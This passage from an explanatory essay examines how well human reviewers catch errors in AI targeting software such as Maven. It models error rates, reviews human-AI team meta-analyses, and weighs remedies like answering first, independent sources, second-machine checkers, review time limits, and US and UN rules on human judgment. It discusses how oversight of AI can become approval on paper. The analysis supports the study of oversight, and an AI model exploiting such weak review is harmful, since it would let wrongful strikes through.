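| 20% wrong | 15.2% | 4.8% |
| 5% wrong | 6.8% | 1.95% |
| 1% wrong | 4.56% | 1.19% |

Even the careful reviewer makes the best software slightly worse, because there are few mistakes left to catch and many correct answers to spoil.

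In Linda Skitka's flight-simulator experiment, students responded correctly to just under half of the events where the computer aid failed, but got about 6% of the other events wrong. Together, they and the aid were wrong 11.3% of the time. A machine that only carried out the aid's prompts would have been wrong 12% of the time, so the students' checking lowered the error rate by less than one percentage point.

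The formula counts all errors equally. If the reviewer can only approve or refuse strikes, each mistake caught prevents a wrongful attack, and each wrong override spares a valid target. The hasty reviewer in the 5% example prevents 20 wrongful attacks and refuses 38 valid ones. This does more good than harm if a wrongful attack is more than 1.9 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Refusing to bomb a warehouse usually does little harm, since staff can look again tomorrow, but refusing to fire at an incoming missile may mean losing the ship.

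Telling reviewers to be more suspicious will probably make them reject more of the software's correct advice as well as more of its mistakes. To catch more mistakes without rejecting more correct advice, reviewers need better information, more skill or more time to use them. If the software fails mainly on blurred images, reviewers will catch fewer mistakes than their usual accuracy suggests, because they will find those images hard too.

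### Are two heads better than one?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

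People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. In identifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 81%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored only 55%, and together they reached 69%. The people identifying birds must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes (*c*), since accepting all its correct answers would have given only 73%. The people reading hotel reviews must have overridden at least 5% of the AI's correct answers (*o*).

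Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the software. That is plausible, though they did not test it directly. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Armed forces describe their targeting software as working the same way.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). The second figure uses only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. The researchers themselves checked only samples of 30 papers at each step, so some extraction errors may remain.

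These averages cover very different tasks and can't predict how a targeting cell would perform, but they do suggest where a check is most likely to help. While army analysts were much better than Maven at identifying objects, there was good reason to expect human review to catch errors. If the software becomes better than the analysts, that reason disappears unless they have information it lacks, such as where a friendly patrol went that morning.

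### Judging before seeing the advice

A reviewer who has to answer before seeing the software's answer cannot simply adopt it, and any disagreement becomes visible. Suppose the software is right 95% of the time and the reviewer 80%, with independent errors and only two possible answers. They will disagree in 23% of cases, and when they agree, they will be wrong only 1.3% of the time. If a second team examines the disagreements and gets 90% of them right, the overall error rate falls from 5% to 3.3%, but the team has to examine 230 of every 1,000 cases.

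Answering before seeing the machine's advice does not by itself make people stick to a correct answer. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' drone simulation answered first and still reversed most of their answers when a robot disagreed at random. The West Point cadets also answered first and seldom followed wrong advice, but because every cadet did so, their results can't show how much it helped. The main benefit of answering first may come from sending disagreements between the person and the machine to somebody else.

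### A source the machine did not use

A second source can expose the first one's mistake only if it doesn't repeat it. Two Patriot batteries misidentified the aircraft in the same way before one of the 2003 shootdowns. In Skitka's follow-up study, two people looking at the same screen did no better than one person. In the radar post, a telephone call to the airport would be a better check than a second officer reading the same display.

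The reviewer also has to use the source. If it would expose 90% of the software's mistakes but the reviewer consults it only half the time, *c* is 45%. Before the Minab strike, for example, staff missed the analyst's note about the school. The military evidence for this remedy comes from such accidents, not controlled trials, but it is fairly strong because in several cases we can identify the information that would have revealed the mistake.

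### Reasons and uncertainty on the screen

Designers often propose showing users why the software reached its answer or how confident it is. In the 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference to how well people and software performed together. The 2026 analysis linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat that result as exploratory, since experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways from those without them.

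The closest military test is the experiment with Belgian cadets, who made equally good choices whether or not the screen showed a scale of the risk to allies. They already made good choices more than 90% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

An explanation is most useful when it contains something a person can check. A reviewer who reads "Military site, last confirmed in 2013" knows to look for a newer image, whereas "Tank, 92%" includes nothing they can check.

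### Practice with failures

The best evidence for training people to catch a machine's mistakes comes from Skitka's work on training people about automation bias and from the US Navy's early experiments, in which people caught more faults when the software's reliability varied. The military evidence is weaker because Hawley's account of Patriot crews, which suggests that they needed such practice, is a history rather than a trial.

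Training with too many staged failures could teach crews to reject the software's advice too often. Suppose crews train with software that fails in one case out of five, and learn to catch 80% of its mistakes but also override 8% of its correct answers. In training, that reduces the error rate from 20% to 10.4%. If the real software is wrong only 1% of the time, the same habits raise the error rate from 1% to 8.1%. Instructors can reduce this risk by teaching crews how a particular system fails, such as by mistaking buses for troop carriers in snow, and how often.

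### A minimum review time

Critics told a hearing in Washington in September 2026 that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A minimum review time helps only if the reviewer has something to examine. Extending a review from twenty seconds to two minutes, for example, would not help an officer who checks only that the target is male.

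Salatino and colleagues' experiment with time limits doesn't test this remedy, because it didn't measure how many wrong recommendations the cadets and officers caught, and even the longer limit was only 15 seconds.

A longer minimum review time would also limit the number of targets processed. If each person in a cell of 20 had to spend at least five minutes on a target, the cell could process at most 240 an hour, instead of the 1,000 that Army leaders hoped for. At the same error rate, it would make about a quarter as many errors. Commanders would have to accept losing some valid targets, and the rule would be unworkable for missile defence.

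### Leaving the choice to people

Another approach is to let software gather and analyse information without recommending an action. Onnasch and colleagues' meta-analysis gives this some support, but the Belgian cadets chose about as well with a recommendation as without one.

A related approach is to divide the work between people and AI, but only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis gave them separate parts of a task in advance. The average result of those three was positive (*g* = 0.22), with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided some of the work, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the two did better alone, but it can't show that the division caused the improvement.

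In a targeting staff, software might search 3,000 images for vehicles while an officer investigates who is in the few vehicles that matter. This seems more promising than asking the officer to repeat the software's search, because each does the part they are better at. The approach still needs to be tested with military staff and realistic targets.

### A second machine as checker

Software can review thousands of recommendations without the lapses in attention that people have. Suppose a second program checks the first program's recommendations and flags 70% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, it would flag 35 of those and about 48 correct ones. A person could then examine 83 cases carefully instead of glancing at 1,000. But staff may stop looking at the other 917, which would still contain 15 mistakes.

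The two programs also need to make different mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues audited their AI agents with a model from a different family, but warned that models from different families may still make similar errors. Central Command has had Maven recheck intelligence since Minab, but has published no figures on the results.

Machine checkers have worked best with simple rules. C-RAM, for instance, blocks fire near friendly aircraft. A program could similarly block any strike on a listed hospital, as long as someone keeps the list up to date.

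### What the rules require

The current US Directive 3000.09, dated January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense also requires rigorous checks of hardware and software. A summary by the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, adds that weapons must have performed reliably under realistic conditions.

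The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, because commanders can exercise judgment before they activate a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the new version left ambiguities in the 2012 text unresolved. A Senate committee's defence bill for 2027 would require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would give that phrase more legal force but would not make it more precise.

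The US-led political declaration of 2023 mentions automation bias and calls for training to reduce it, but it is not binding. The *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft from the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems, covers a wider set of measures. It says states should prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", provide understandable interfaces, train operators in what a weapon can and cannot do, and limit the duration, area and number of its attacks.

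Russia, the United States and some other countries then weakened the draft, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The final report, which the group adopted by consensus in September 2026, kept the need for human control and judgment but dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch does not list automation bias among the deletions, but operators would find it harder to know when to distrust a weapon that is not reliable and explainable.

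Governments also disagree about what the agreed wording means. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said the wording sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the countries agreed in November only to keep talking until 2028, after Russia blocked formal negotiations.

The UN text also leaves out decision-support software such as Maven. Automation bias matters at least as much with such software, because a person's approval is supposed to be the safeguard.

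The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommended restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus that carries troops in the morning may carry civilians in the afternoon, while a tank remains a military object. This restriction would lower *m*, so it would help even if operators caught none of the remaining mistakes.

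### Approval on paper

None of these rules sets a minimum for *c* or a maximum for *o*. A force could therefore add an "approve" button, train its officers for an afternoon, and say that a human makes every decision. If those officers catch 2% of the mistakes and never override a correct answer, they reduce a 5% error rate only to 4.9%. The button could even do harm if commanders accept worse software because a person will check it. If the software has an 8% error rate, the joint rate is 7.8%, and the officer who clicked "approve" may take the blame.

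This is a strong objection to rules that require only human approval, but a weaker one to human review. The people identifying birds corrected most of the AI's mistakes, and officials with time to read the underlying intelligence stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship. Both groups had relevant skill or information and could act on what they found.

A force can test how well its own reviewers catch the machine's mistakes. In an exercise, organisers could hide 50 wrong targets among 950 correct ones and count how many of each the staff reject. If the staff reject 20 of the wrong ones, *c*, the share of wrong targets they catch, is about 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 54%. The organisers would need to use realistic workloads and keep the test unannounced, because people look harder for mistakes when they expect them to be planted.

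Rules could require such tests and set limits for each kind of decision. A staff that fails could get more time, better sources or fewer targets, and then repeat the test. In missile defence, the results may show that no reviewer can help in the seconds available. Commanders would then have to make the important judgments earlier, when they decide where the system may fire by itself and what it may fire at.
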